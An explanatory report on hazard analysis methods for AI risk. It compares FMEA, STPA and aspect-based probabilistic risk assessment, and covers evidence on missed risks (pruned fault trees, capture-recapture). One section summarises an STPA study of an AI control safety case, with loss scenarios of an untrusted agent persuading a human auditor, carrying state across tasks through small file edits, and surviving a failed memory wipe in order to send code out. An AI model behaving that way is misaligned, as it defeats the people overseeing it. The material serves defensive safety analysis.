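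A fishbone diagram also works back from a problem, but it groups causes under headings instead of connecting them with logic gates. The team writes the problem at the head of a spine, adds a branch for each broad group of causes (often people, methods, machines, materials, measurements and environment) and suggests causes under each. The headings help the team consider causes outside the machine. The method has no fixed set of questions below the headings, so a finished diagram shows only that the team considered each heading.

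STPA, the System-Theoretic Process Analysis that Goemans and colleagues mention as possible evidence for their side-claim about domains, looks for inadequate control. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, describes four stages:

1. Analysts name the losses that the people affected want to avoid, and the hazards that could lead to them. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions.
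2. They draw a control structure. It shows the controllers (people, teams, programs or AI agents), the commands they give, called control actions, and the feedback they receive.
3. They ask whether each control action could cause a hazard if the controller does not give it, gives it, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or applies it for too long or too short a time.
4. They work out why each unsafe control action might occur, or why a safe one might not take effect. Each explanation is a "loss scenario".

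A controller either gives a command or does not, so the questions in stage 3 cover every case for the commands in the diagram. The questions about timing and duration help analysts notice cases they might overlook if they asked only whether giving the command is safe. Stage 4 has no such logical guarantee, because there is no limit to the reasons a command can go wrong.

### A coding agent analysed twice

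Suppose a company gives a coding agent access to its repositories. An engineer assigns the agent a task and grants it access to the code it needs. The agent writes a change, a test runner checks it, a human reviewer approves it, and a release system sends it to customers. A logging service records the agent's actions, and an administrator can suspend the agent. The company wants to avoid releasing code that damages customers' systems or exposes their data.

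An FMEA gives each component at least one row. These are some of the entries it might contain:

| Component | Failure mode | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Writes plausible but incorrect code | A defect reaches the tests and the reviewer |
| Language model | Names a software package that does not exist | The installation stops with an error |
| Test runner | Crashes but reports a pass | The reviewer trusts a change that nothing has tested |
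| Access system | Fails to withdraw permissions after a task | The agent can still change code it no longer needs |
| Logging service | Drops records when its disk is full | Investigators cannot reconstruct what the agent did |

An STPA of the same system starts from the commands:

| Control action | How it becomes unsafe | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer approves a change | Giving it causes a hazard | Two changes, each harmless alone, together remove an access check |
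| Reviewer approves a change | Wrong order | The agent amends the change after the approval |
| Administrator suspends the agent | The administrator does not give it | Alerts go to an engineer with a deadline, who does not pass them on |
| Administrator suspends the agent | Wrong time | The agent is halfway through a database update, and customer records stay unprotected |
| Engineer grants access | Lasts too long | The engineer leaves the access in place for the next task |

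The two harmless changes would probably not appear in the FMEA, because no component failed. The agent wrote what the engineer asked for, the tests gave correct results and the reviewer judged each change correctly. An analyst could list the reviewer as a component with the failure mode "approves a harmful change", but that row would not show that a reviewer who looks at one change at a time cannot see the problem. The FMEA would probably also miss the badly timed suspension, because the administrator and the suspension command both work as intended.

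FMEA is better than STPA at finding ordinary faults in parts that get little attention. An FMEA has a row for the logging service because the service is on the parts list, whereas the STPA table has none because the service gives no commands. STPA analysts could still find the full disk in stage 4 by asking why an administrator did not suspend the agent, but only if they had drawn the log as feedback and then asked how it might fail.

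Both tables list access that lasts too long, but they give different causes. In the FMEA, the access system fails to carry out engineers' requests to withdraw access, so a company might repair the system. The cause in the STPA is that engineers can extend permissions indefinitely, which a company might address by writing a rule for them. A company that had only one of the tables might fix the cause it lists and miss the other.

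With either procedure, analysts are unlikely to find the risk from the made-up package name unless the system description includes the public package registry. Without it, the FMEA lists the failure but gives its effect as an error message, so the analysts would rank it near the bottom, and the STPA does not list the failure at all. If the analysts add the registry, the effect in the FMEA becomes "the agent installs an attacker's package". In the STPA, the command "install this package" becomes unsafe whenever a stranger controls the name.

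An FMEA can also miss harms that require two failures at once, because analysts consider failures one at a time. A fault tree represents such combinations directly with AND gates, but it covers only the harm at the top of the tree.

### The STPA study of an AI control safety case

Mylius applied STPA to *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak et al., 2025). "AI control" means safeguards intended to prevent an AI system from causing harm even if it tries to. The sketch concerns an AI agent that an AI company uses internally to run research experiments. The agent works with confidential code, can read and write files in a local repository, and can browse the web. Nobody knows whether the agent is trustworthy. The safety case is an argument that the company's safeguards would stop it from sending the code outside the company.

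Mylius analysed only the deployment period. Before deployment, a "blue team" develops the safeguards and a "red team" tests them by designing attacks. Mylius assumed that this work had been done. The table of entities relevant to deployment has 14 entries, including the agent, a less capable model that the company trusts to monitor it, a human auditor, the blue team and the software that passes tasks and answers between them. The table also lists the internet, but as outside the system boundary.

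The study names six losses, all to the company, and concentrates on the unauthorised loss of intellectual property. Mylius assumed that an earlier threat modelling exercise had produced 18 hazards and took one of them forward, that the agent transmits sensitive data to outsiders. Inverting the hazard gives a constraint, that the agent must not do so. Mylius then drew the control structure, put the stage 3 questions to its control actions and found several unsafe versions of each. To show how the last stage works, he developed four of them into loss scenarios:

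- The blue team detects an attempt to send data out but delays the shutdown because of pressure to finish important research. Security staff lack the authority to overrule research managers, and decision-makers underestimate the damage.
- The software orders the agent's memory to be wiped between tasks, but a bug leaves some of it intact. No check confirms that the wipe worked.
- The human auditor approves a suspicious piece of work because the agent has persuaded them to. The agent has a channel for persuasive messages, the company does not rotate auditors, and nobody reviews the auditor's decision.
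- The agent keeps information from one task to the next by making small changes to files it has permission to edit. The automatic code review does not ask whether those files are relevant to the task.

These scenarios add human and organisational causes to technical ones. Some involve no malfunction. In the first, the shutdown procedure works, but its designers did not foresee the pressure on the people who would use it. The third can happen only if there is a route for persuasion and an auditor who can be persuaded, so an analyst who checked the software and the staff separately could miss it. Mylius argues that addressing such factors would make the safety case stronger.

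The study does not show how much more STPA finds than other methods. Mylius notes that the original sketch was not meant to be exhaustive, so a full safety case might have included the factors missing from it. He also accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same factors. The four unsafe control actions are illustrations, and he does not claim that they matter more than the rest. Measuring the difference between methods would require separate teams to analyse the same system, each with a different method.

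The analysed system is hypothetical, and a real control structure would include further safeguards, such as isolation of the agent and tools that detect data leaving the network. Mylius therefore recommends a trial on a real system, with information from its developers. STPA also takes time and expertise. It relies on qualitative judgement, which he considers appropriate where data are scarce and the harm could be severe. To show that the effort can be modest, he cites a pilot on service reliability at Google, in which two engineers working part-time for five months found defects. An analysis done at the outset would "likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents", but this is a judgement in hindsight about conventional services and does not show how many hazards STPA would find in an AI system.

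The source of the 18 hazards matters more for the completeness claim than any of these caveats. STPA traced how one of the hazards could come about, but the list came from a threat model that the study took as given. If the threat model had omitted a hazard, examining control actions would not necessarily have revealed it. Mylius expects STPA results to prompt updates to threat models, so the process can correct some omissions, but it has no step that tests whether the initial list is complete.

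Mylius also proposes building the safety case from the analysis. The claim that the system is safe rests on claims that it prevents each loss. Those rest on claims about hazards, control actions, unsafe control actions and loss scenarios, with the safeguards as evidence at the lowest level. This structure makes it easier to find the claims that need revision when the system changes. He adds that it can build confidence that the case has missed no causal factor. But each step down is a decomposition, and needs a side-claim like those in Goemans and colleagues' template. Stage 3 can support the side-claim about unsafe control actions, but the side-claims about losses, hazards and loss scenarios need other evidence.

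### Starting from aspects of the system

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, replace the parts list with a general taxonomy of what an AI system can do, know, reach and affect. It has four categories:

- Capabilities are the system's abilities, such as planning.
- Domain knowledge is expertise that could enable harm, for example in biology or cybersecurity.
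- Affordances are the inputs, settings and surroundings that let the system act, such as internet access.
- Impact domains are where harm occurs, among individuals, in society or in the biosphere.

The taxonomy by Wisakanto and colleagues has five levels, from broadest to narrowest: categories, groups of aspects, individual aspects, clusters of hazards and single hazards. They derived it from what any intelligent system needs to perceive its environment, process information and act. They aim for comprehensive coverage only at the top three levels. The hazards at the bottom level are examples, and assessors have to add those that fit their own system, drawing on catalogues, incident records and experts.

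To get from an aspect to a scenario, assessors first treat the aspect as a bottleneck, holding everything else fixed and asking what harm would become possible if the aspect were as strong as it plausibly could be. They consider harm from competence, where the system succeeds at something harmful, and from incompetence, where it fails at something useful. Deeper assessments also examine pairs of aspects. Assessors then build a causal chain, either forwards from the aspect or backwards from the harm, and estimate the scenario's severity and likelihood.

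For the coding agent, an assessor might select the affordance of installing outside software. Under the competence question, the assessor considers an agent that installs tools for an attack. Under the incompetence question, the assessor considers an agent that installs the wrong software, and might then think of made-up package names. The method therefore gives the assessor a reason to examine the registry even if no diagram shows it, but it does not guarantee that the assessor will think of an attacker who registers the names in advance.

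Wisakanto and colleagues chose breadth over depth, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. They do not claim to list every hazard, and *A Framework for Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems*, on the PRA for AI project's website, describes an exhaustive mapping of the paths from aspects to harms as impractical. The framework has no general rule for when assessors have found enough scenarios for an aspect. The criteria depend on the aspect, the context and the information available, and assessors record their reasons before moving on.

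Coverage also depends on which protocol the assessors use. The simplest protocols cover groups of aspects, while the most thorough examine individual aspects, their interactions and the ways harm spreads through society. Two developers could therefore both report using the framework after asking very different numbers of questions. Each assessment has a code that identifies its protocol, so a reviewer can at least tell the two assessments apart.

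The framework's summary of risk needs careful interpretation in a safety case that limits total risk. Assessors place each scenario in one of six severity bands and one of nine likelihood bands, and a table gives the corresponding risk level from 0 to 9. The report card shows the highest level for each group of aspects, so that minor scenarios do not dilute a serious one. But the card would show the same level for twelve equally risky scenarios as for one. The accompanying matrix counts the scenarios in each band. A developer could use these counts to estimate total risk, though the estimate would be rough because a likelihood band can span a factor of ten.

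The evidence for the framework so far is mainly expert opinion. Specialists in high-consequence risks reviewed it and praised how it breaks down scenarios, records uncertainty and works in both causal directions. They also asked for exercises to calibrate assessors before they begin an assessment. Wisakanto and colleagues describe the workbook that implements the framework as undergoing "initial user testing", and say that its design could support future studies of how well it covers hazards. The workbook's page on the PRA for AI website lists a detailed case study among the upcoming features and gives June 2025 as the expected date of the next release. Jackson and colleagues call the method "robust and defensible", but their assessment is not independent because Wisakanto is a co-author.

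### Whether the methods suit AI systems

The main objection to using established procedures for AI is that engineers developed them for systems with a known design and clear limits. Jackson and colleagues argue that classical risk assessment assumes analysts can identify most failure modes in advance. This assumption holds in nuclear power and aerospace, where engineers can specify and bound the ways a system fails. It fits general-purpose AI systems poorly because they operate in open-ended environments and can fail in ways that hide their errors.

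Engineers can calculate the reliability of a power network from its generators, lines and breakers, but Wisakanto and colleagues point out that nobody can divide a neural network into parts in this way. Developers fit a neural network's internal structure to data instead of designing it, so, as Touzet and colleagues put it, they have no complete blueprint of the system's internal logic. An AI model's behaviour can also change with each new version, and a capable system might get around a safeguard in a way its designers never considered. Ziosi and colleagues note that most AI risk management standards predate general-purpose systems and address narrow ones.

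The objection affects each procedure differently. HAZOP looks for deviations from what a system is supposed to do, but a general-purpose model has no full specification of that. FMEA can treat the model as one component, but then most of the relevant behaviour falls in a single row of the table, and nobody can list that row's failure modes. STPA needs the commands that pass between controllers, which people can often observe without understanding what happens inside the model.

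Mylius bases his reply on this difference. The model is only one part of a larger system that includes filters, monitors, identity checks and emergency procedures, all of which people designed. Hazards can arise from interactions among these parts, and analysts can study those interactions while researchers continue to investigate the model. STPA also does not assume that harm begins with a malfunction, so an opaque model that works as intended does not prevent the analysis.

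This answers the objection for the model's surroundings. To extend the answer to the model itself, analysts could assume that the model may produce any output its connections allow, and then examine where each output could go. If the coding agent's only connections are write access to three repositories, they can ask what the worst change to each would do without predicting which changes the agent will make. The analysis then depends on a list of connections, which engineers can check. It becomes much harder when a connection leads to a person, because a text channel can carry any argument, instruction or deception. The persuaded auditor in Mylius's study is an example.

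Older industries also had to analyse a component that nobody designed, the human operator, and did so by observing what operators do and how often they make mistakes. This weakens the claim that hazard analysis requires a blueprint of every part. But people change slowly and their employers have decades of records of their mistakes, whereas the records for one AI model may not apply to its successor.

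Wisakanto and colleagues respond by changing the method to use aspects, which do not require a parts list, and broad bands of likelihood, which do not require a long record of failures. This makes the standard of coverage less definite, because an auditor has nothing as concrete as a machine against which to check a taxonomy of aspects. They acknowledge that the categories may also anchor assessors and draw their attention away from unconventional risks, and that the method cannot fully address unknown unknowns.

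Touzet and colleagues think developers should adapt the classical tools, but doubt that these tools can provide all the assurance society will want. In the five industries they compared (nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations), risk managers combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against the worst events. Such guarantees are hard to give for current AI models because the models are opaque, so Touzet and colleagues call for research on AI systems whose safety people can verify. Jackson and colleagues likewise conclude that no single tradition of risk modelling is sufficient, and that researchers are still building a combined approach.

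### What following the procedure proves

When a developer says it followed a hazard analysis procedure, its records can show that the analysts examined every item in their model of the system. To claim that the list of risk sources is complete, the developer also needs that model to include everything that could give rise to an important share of the risk. The procedure starts from the assumption that it does.

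The residual risk from unlisted sources therefore has two parts: *U*ᵢ, from sources inside the model that the analysts failed to recognise, and *U*ₒ, from sources outside it. Together they have to fit within the tolerable risk minus the listed risk:

*U*ᵢ + *U*ₒ ≤ *T* − *L*.

A careful procedure reduces *U*ᵢ, though not to zero, since analysts can still answer the right question incorrectly. It does little to reduce *U*ₒ. In the original coding agent example, the company could accept at most 4 in 100,000 from unlisted sources, and the malicious packages contributed 30 in 100,000. If the registry was outside the model, the system would have exceeded its limit even if the analysis had found every risk source inside it.

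A second procedure helps with *U*ₒ only if it starts from a different description. The FMEA and the STPA of the coding agent would both show no serious risk from packages because neither description included the registry, so the matching results would not be independent confirmation. A more useful check would be to have a separate team draw its own diagram without seeing the first, and then compare the two.

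Developers can also compare the diagram with the running system. Network records may reveal connections that nobody drew, and release records may show that some changes bypass the reviewer through an emergency route. Watching reviewers at work may show that they approve changes in batches. These checks find parts of the system that already exist and leave traces. They are unlikely to reveal an attacker who has not yet registered a package name, or a use that customers have not yet invented.

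The comparison is valid only for the system as it was when the comparison was made. Suppose a control structure has 24 control actions, which give 96 questions in stage 3. Connecting the agent to a new tool may add one control action and four questions, but it can also change the answers to the original 96, since a command that was safe may become unsafe once the agent can reach customer data. A developer that answers only the four new questions will have a full table but will not have repeated the analysis.

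## Experiments on how much analysts miss

Experiments can partly measure how much analysts miss, both inside their model of a system and outside it. Most of the controlled evidence comes from psychology and hospital safety. Some researchers have removed entries from a finished list to see whether people allowed for the missing ones. Others have had separate teams analyse the same system and compared their lists.

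### The pruned fault tree

*Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) tested how the layout of a fault tree affects people's judgement of it. The tree showed reasons a car might fail to start. It had six branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems and mischief), with specific causes under each, and a seventh labelled "all other problems".

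*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes the design. One group of college students saw the full tree, and two other groups saw trees with three branches removed. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged under each branch. The researchers warned them that the named branches probably didn't cover every possibility. The researchers later repeated the test with professional mechanics, who had an average of about 15 years' experience.

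People who fully accounted for the missing branches would have added those branches' whole share to "all other problems". The last column of the table shows what that figure would have been, based on the estimates of the people who saw the full tree.

| Group | People | Branches removed | Share given to "all other problems" | Share with full allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 93 | None | 7.8% | |
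| Students | 29 | Starting, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students | 26 | Battery, fuel, other engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | 13 | None | 6.0% | |
| Mechanics | 16 | Starting, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

With the starting, ignition and mischief branches removed, the students should have raised their estimate for "all other problems" by 39 percentage points. They raised it by about 6 and spread the rest over the branches still shown. For example, their estimate for the battery rose from 26% to 43%.

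Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. That seems a little harsh, since on the same pruned tree the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share to "all other problems" and the students only 16%. The groups of mechanics were small, but a later experiment in Ofir's *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000) also found that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate. Even these people adjusted too little.

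A second study by Slovic and colleagues replicated the result and also found that people who saw a pruned tree gave a lower overall probability that the car would fail to start. This is more worrying because it means an incomplete list can lower a reader's estimate of the total risk, as well as shift risk from the missing entries to the visible ones.

The coding company in the earlier example had listed risks of 6 in 100,000 and a limit of 10. Suppose it asks its analysts what share of the total risk comes from sources missing from the list. If the share is *s*, the unlisted risk is

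*U* = *L* × *s* / (1 − *s*).

If the company estimates the unlisted share at 14%, the students' figure, the unlisted risk is about 1 in 100,000 and the total is 7 in 100,000, well under the limit. If the right share is 46.8%, the unlisted risk is about 5.3 in 100,000 and the total is 11.3 in 100,000, which is over the limit. These percentages are about students and cars, so the company could not use them to correct its own estimate, but it would have little reason to trust the 14%.

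The experiment measures error imperfectly because the "full allowance" figures come from other people's estimates, which nobody compared with repair records. Students who saw a mischief branch may have given mischief too much weight because it was in front of them. If so, some of the difference between the groups is an error by those who saw the full tree. The participants also estimated the size of a gap, which is a different task from searching for what belongs in it.

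### Why people allow too little for omissions

Slovic and colleagues explain the result by availability, the tendency to judge something likely if examples come easily to mind. People can read examples off the branches they are shown, but they have to think of the missing causes themselves.

*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested availability against two other explanations. One is ambiguity about where a cause belongs. For example, a person who thinks of a flat battery but finds no battery heading may count it as an ignition problem. The other is credibility, meaning that people trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. To isolate the effect of availability, Russo and Kolzow varied the credibility of the cover story and separately observed people coming up with causes.

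The 1978 figures are weak evidence that ambiguity between branches played a part. Without the battery, fuel and engine branches, the students' estimate for the ignition system rose by a factor of 2.4, but their estimate for mischief rose by a factor of only 1.4. A battery fault is easier to mistake for an ignition fault than for mischief. However, the researchers did not design the comparison to test this, and other explanations would fit.

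The number of headings may also affect people's estimates. The subtitle of *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* names a bias toward the "ignorance prior", the equal split a person would choose if they knew nothing about the categories. An equal split gives each heading 14% when there are seven and 25% when there are four. People who start from an equal split and adjust too little will give "all other problems" a share that depends on how many headings they were shown. Similarly, Fischhoff and colleagues found that people gave a branch more weight when it appeared as two separate branches. The equal split cannot explain everything, since both pruned trees had four headings and the students still gave "all other problems" 14% on one and 23% on the other.

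These explanations call for different remedies in a safety case. If availability is the cause, reviewers should write down their own risk sources before they see the developer's list. If the headings are ambiguous, clearer definitions would help. If reviewers trust the list too much, the developer could tell them which parts of the search it considers weak. An effect from the number of headings is harder to remove, because every list has some number of headings. The developer could at least ask for the estimate twice, with the same sources under four headings and then under twelve, and compare the answers.

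### Two workshops on one clinic

Mylius's study of STPA left open how much one hazard analysis method finds that another misses. *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) compared what different methods found at a London service for patients on warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots and requires regular blood tests.

Two workshops took place on the same day. One took two hours and used the Structured What-If Technique (SWIFT), in which a facilitator goes through a process and asks what would happen if each step went wrong. The other took six hours and used a version of FMEA adapted for health care. Each workshop had three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer. No participant attended both, but the same facilitators ran them, and both groups worked from the same diagram of the clinic's tasks.

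The SWIFT group identified 61 risks and the FMEA group 72. Two of the researchers then compared the lists.

| | SWIFT list | FMEA list |
|---|---|---|
| Full match in the other list | 17 | 16 |
| Partial match | 11 | 14 |
| No match | 33 | 42 |
| Total | 61 | 72 |

The two counts of full matches differ by one because one entry on a list sometimes covered two on the other. Agreement also varied between the clinic's tasks. For the blood test, each group found five risks, and four of them matched. For scheduling appointments, the SWIFT group found five risks and the FMEA group found thirteen, with no full matches and one partial match.

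The two groups' lists overlapped no more on serious risks than on others. The FMEA group gave its highest rating to 12 of the risks it wanted to analyse further. None of these fully matched a risk on the SWIFT list, and seven had no match at all, including the risk of recording an incorrect dose. Even so, nine of the ten participants said their workshop had identified the most serious hazards.

Potts and colleagues also compared both lists with what the service had learned from investigating incidents, interviewing staff and holding governance meetings. Those sources pointed to communication with other health services, especially family doctors, as a key problem. The workshops largely missed it because the task diagram covered only work under the clinic's control, which made it a risk outside the model, as described in the previous section. Some other gaps are harder to excuse. Neither group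 mentioned hygiene or the safe handling of needles, although the clinic takes blood samples. The FMEA group discussed whether patients understood their treatment, but set the subject aside because it didn't fit the structure of the analysis.

A different group of five people used each method, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the method from the effect of the people. The FMEA group also had three times as long. Lists can diverge even when groups use the same method. Potts and colleagues cite an earlier test by Nada Shebl and others in which two groups applied FMEA to the same process. The groups mapped the process in similar ways but found only a few risks in common.

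Analysts can still omit risks when they have a good description of the system. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, examined the work of two FMEA teams at English teaching hospitals, who had analysed the use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. A researcher followed pharmacists on the wards for two weeks, watched nurses prepare and give the drugs, and drew an independent chart of the process. The teams' charts contained the same main steps as the researcher's.

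Shebl and colleagues then looked at 22 relevant incidents that staff had reported over three years. Thirteen were of a type on the teams' lists. Of the other nine, seven were omitted doses and two were prescriptions that specified the wrong route of administration. Omitted doses were the most commonly reported failure, but neither team had listed them, even though giving the drug was a step on their charts. One senior doctor who reviewed the results noticed further gaps, such as failures to check for allergies.

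The figure of 13 out of 22 is not a general detection rate. Staff do not report every incident, and all the incidents that matched the teams' lists had caused minor harm or none, so the comparison provides little evidence about rare and severe failures. It is useful because it shows that the teams missed failures that are easy to imagine, such as a nurse forgetting a dose.

### Estimating what both teams missed

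The overlap between two lists can also give an estimate of how many items are on neither. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch some fish in a pond, mark them and put them back, then catch a second batch. If half of the second batch have marks, the first catch probably contained about half the fish in the pond.

Suppose team A finds 40 risk sources, team B finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. Team A found 20 of B's 30 sources, or two-thirds. If B's list is a fair sample of all the sources, A found about two-thirds of those as well, so the estimated total *N* satisfies 40/*N* = 20/30. In general, for lists of *a* and *b* sources with *m* in common,

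*N* ≈ *a* × *b* / *m* = 40 × 30 / 20 = 60.

The two lists contain 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different sources, so about 10 of the 60 are on neither list. Multiplying the teams' omission rates gives the same figure, because team A missed a third of the sources, team B missed half, and a sixth of 60 is 10.

Chance alone makes this estimate rough. The Chapman method, a standard correction for small samples, adds one to each number and subtracts one from the result, which gives 59.5 here. The standard error is about 5 by the usual formula, so the true total could plausibly be anywhere from the 50 sources already known to about 70. The teams may therefore have missed anywhere from none to about 20.

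Potts and colleagues applied the Chapman method to their two workshops. They counted each partial match as half a match, so the FMEA group had found 37% of the SWIFT risks and the SWIFT group 32% of the FMEA risks. They estimated that there were 190 risks in total. The two workshops together had found about 110 different risks, which implies that about 80 were on neither list.

This figure is useful to anyone inclined to treat a single workshop as complete, but Potts and colleagues say that it holds only "under certain assumptions". Those assumptions are hard to meet, and would be even harder to meet in AI risk analysis.

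### Shared blind spots

The formula assumes that team B is no more likely to find a source that team A found than one that team A missed. This assumption can fail even if the teams never speak, if both have learned to look for the same things.

Suppose a system has 100 risk sources. Fifty are in the textbooks, and each team has a 70% chance of finding any one of them. The other fifty are unfamiliar, and the chance is only 10%. On average, each team finds 35 familiar sources and 5 unfamiliar ones. They have about 25 in common, nearly all of them familiar. The formula gives

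40 × 40 / 25 = 64.

The teams know of 55 sources between them, so they would conclude that they had missed 9. They have missed 45.

Slovic and colleagues describe how widely people can share a distorted picture of risk. Two American newspapers, one in Oregon and one in Massachusetts, divided their coverage among 41 causes of death in almost the same way, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.98. Both reported far more on homicide than on diseases that kill many more people. The public's estimates of how often each cause occurs correlated with the coverage, though the researchers caution that public opinion may also influence what newspapers cover.

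Experts also tend to overlook certain kinds of risk. Slovic and colleagues list several, including human error, the way people respond to safety measures, and failures that disable supposedly independent systems at the same time. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their control cables were not separated. If most teams are poor at finding such risks, adding a second team does little to reveal them.

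AI developers may well share blind spots too. Ziosi and colleagues observe that many companies' safety frameworks focus on what a model can do and how it tends to behave, and cover its tools and the setting where people use it less systematically. Two such companies could list nearly the same cyberattack and weapons risks while both omitted the public package registry. Because the lists overlapped so much, capture-recapture would give a low estimate of how many risk sources both had missed.

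The formula can also overestimate the total. If one team examines only the software and another only the staff, they might find 40 and 30 sources with just 2 in common, which gives an estimate of 600. The estimate would be that high mostly because the teams divided the work. Both errors may have affected the London workshops' estimate of 190. The two methods use different questions, which would raise the estimate, but the groups shared a diagram, facilitators and employers, which would lower it. The estimate also mostly covers risks inside that diagram, so it leaves out problems like those with family doctors.

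### Matching entries and weighing risks

Deciding whether two groups have found the same risk takes judgement. One of the London groups listed "unaware of patient transport needs", and the other listed a failure to identify patients' special requirements. The researchers called this a partial match, since transport is one such requirement. When two of the researchers first compared the lists independently, their agreement was moderate, at 0.48 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers added the partial match category to deal with the difficult cases.

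The estimated total depends heavily on how partial matches are counted. If only full matches count, the Chapman method gives about 258 risks instead of 190. If every partial match counts as a full one, it gives about 150. The estimated number of risks that both workshops missed therefore ranges from about 45 to about 140.

Developers could abuse this freedom without fabricating any results. Broad entries match more often than narrow ones, so if two teams both write "the agent's code causes damage", their entries will match and they will appear to have missed nothing. A fair comparison needs entries at roughly the same level of detail, and matching rules that the researchers set before they see the lists.

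Even a perfect count of the missing sources would not show how large they are. The London results do not support the assumption that the missing ones are small because big risks are easier to notice. If partial matches count as half, the SWIFT group found about 21% of the 12 risks that the FMEA group rated highest, compared with 32% of the FMEA group's whole list. However, 12 risks are too few to conclude that serious risks are harder to find.

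Researchers could weight each source by its estimated risk. Suppose the 30 sources on team B's list add up to a risk of 8 in 100,000, and the 20 that team A also found account for 7.6 of that. Team A found 67% of the sources on B's list but 95% of the risk. The second figure is more useful for a safety case, but it still depends on the teams' independence and on the estimates for each source. One large risk that both teams missed, like the malicious packages at 30 in 100,000, would make the 95% misleading.

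Comparing two teams' lists gives more reliable evidence against a completeness claim than for one. If team B finds a serious, genuine risk that team A missed, A's list is incomplete, whether or not the two lists are independent. If the lists closely agree, both might be nearly complete, or the teams might think alike.

### Running the experiment on AI risks

Ziosi and colleagues' review of how developers identify AI risks covers structured brainstorming, taxonomies and incident databases, but gives no method for estimating how many risks a search has missed. It cites Potts and colleagues for a description of SWIFT but does not discuss the estimate of 190.

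A study for AI could start with one real system and a written scope. At least three teams, with different training and preferably different employers, would work separately, and each would draw its own diagram before listing risks. Three teams are better than two because each pair of lists gives an estimate of the total number of sources. If the estimate is 60 from teams A and B but 150 from A and C, at least some of the teams are not independent. Agreement among the three estimates would be weaker evidence that the teams are independent, since all three could miss the same sources.

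The people who match entries between teams' lists should not know which team wrote which entry, and the study should report the result under both a strict and a loose matching rule. Researchers must also keep each team's original list, because companies commonly merge everyone's suggestions into a single register, which makes it impossible to measure the overlap.

A developer could run a cheaper version of the pruning experiment on its own reviewers. It would remove a few known risk sources from its list, give the shortened list and a description of the system to people who had not seen the original, and count how many they restored. Unlike capture-recapture, this test has a known right answer. If reviewers restored only two of eight removed sources, the developer should give little weight to their approval of the full list. A good score would be less conclusive, because somebody had already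 found the removed sources.

Language models could supply extra lists with little effort, but they are poor substitutes for independent teams. Two runs of the same model have the same training, and a model may have been trained on the same risk catalogues that the human analysts read. A model could also produce plausible entries that do not apply to the system. In the worked example, 15 such entries on team B's list would raise the estimated total from 60 to 90 and the estimated number of missing sources from 10 to 25. It would be safer to use a model's list to find omissions, with experts checking each suggestion, than to use it in the formula.

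The pruning test would also work for models, provided the developer removes only sources that it discovered itself and has never published. If the removed sources appear in published catalogues, a model could restore them from memory without analysing the system.

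## Expert judgement, risk catalogues and surveys of practice

A developer that cannot pay for several independent teams can ask experts whether its list is missing anything, or compare the list with published risk catalogues. Either check can reveal an omission, but neither gives strong evidence that the list is complete, because both mostly yield risks that people in the field have already thought of.

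### Asking experts

In structured elicitation, a facilitator asks every expert the same questions and records the answers, so that the most confident person does not decide the outcome. One common form is the Delphi method, which MIT Sloan describes as gathering judgements over several rounds to show more clearly where experts agree and disagree. Experts typically answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and then revise their own.

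To use the method to find risk sources, the facilitator has to leave the first round open. Each expert gets a description of the system and lists its risk sources without seeing the developer's list. The facilitator removes the experts' names and merges their lists, and in later rounds the experts add to the merged list and challenge its entries. If the facilitator hands out the developer's list at the start, the experts will mostly judge its entries, and the fault tree experiments suggest that they will underestimate how much it leaves out.

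Experts can also estimate what share of the total risk the list leaves out. Suppose eight of the coding company's ten experts say 5%, which would keep the total well under the limit, and two say 40%, which would use up the whole allowance for unlisted sources. The company learns more by asking the two dissenters what they have in mind than by taking the median of 5%. It can add any source they name to the list. If they can't name one, the company still has to explain why it trusts the other eight.

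An expert panel shows what informed people believe and how much they disagree. The result depends on whom the developer invited, so a reviewer needs to know the experts' fields and employers, and who declined to take part.

### Workshops that run until the ideas stop

Some teams keep holding workshops until no new entries appear, a point that interview researchers call saturation. A team might stop after three sessions in a row without a new risk source. This rule is easy to follow and makes some omissions unlikely. If a source has a 50% chance of coming up in any one session, the chance that three independent sessions all miss it is only about 13%. But if the source has a 5% chance per session, the chance that all three miss it is 86%. Three sessions without a new entry are therefore weak evidence that the list includes the sources that are hard to think of.

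The pattern of repeated entries gives a better measure than silence does. Suppose twelve experts write separate lists with 200 entries in total, which describe 60 different sources, and only one expert named each of 10 of those sources. A method developed by Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good puts the chance that the next entry will be new at roughly the number of sources named once divided by the number of entries:

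10 / 200 = 5%.

The 5% figure weights each risk source by how readily people think of it. A source that nobody thinks of can still pose a large risk, so the figure does not estimate how much of the risk is missing from the list. It also applies only to further entries from similar experts.

Saturation is most often misleading when that last condition fails. Suppose the coding company fills its workshops with machine learning engineers, each of whom has a 1% chance of thinking of the made-up package names. Ten engineers together have about a 10% chance of finding the risk. A single specialist in attacks on software suppliers might have a 30% chance, about the same as 35 engineers. The engineers would probably reach saturation long before anyone mentioned packages, and if none of them knew that strangers can register package names, more sessions would not help.

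Workshop participants may also stop suggesting new risks because they are tired or don't want to contradict a manager. Broad entries keep the list from growing too, because a facilitator can file almost any new idea under them.

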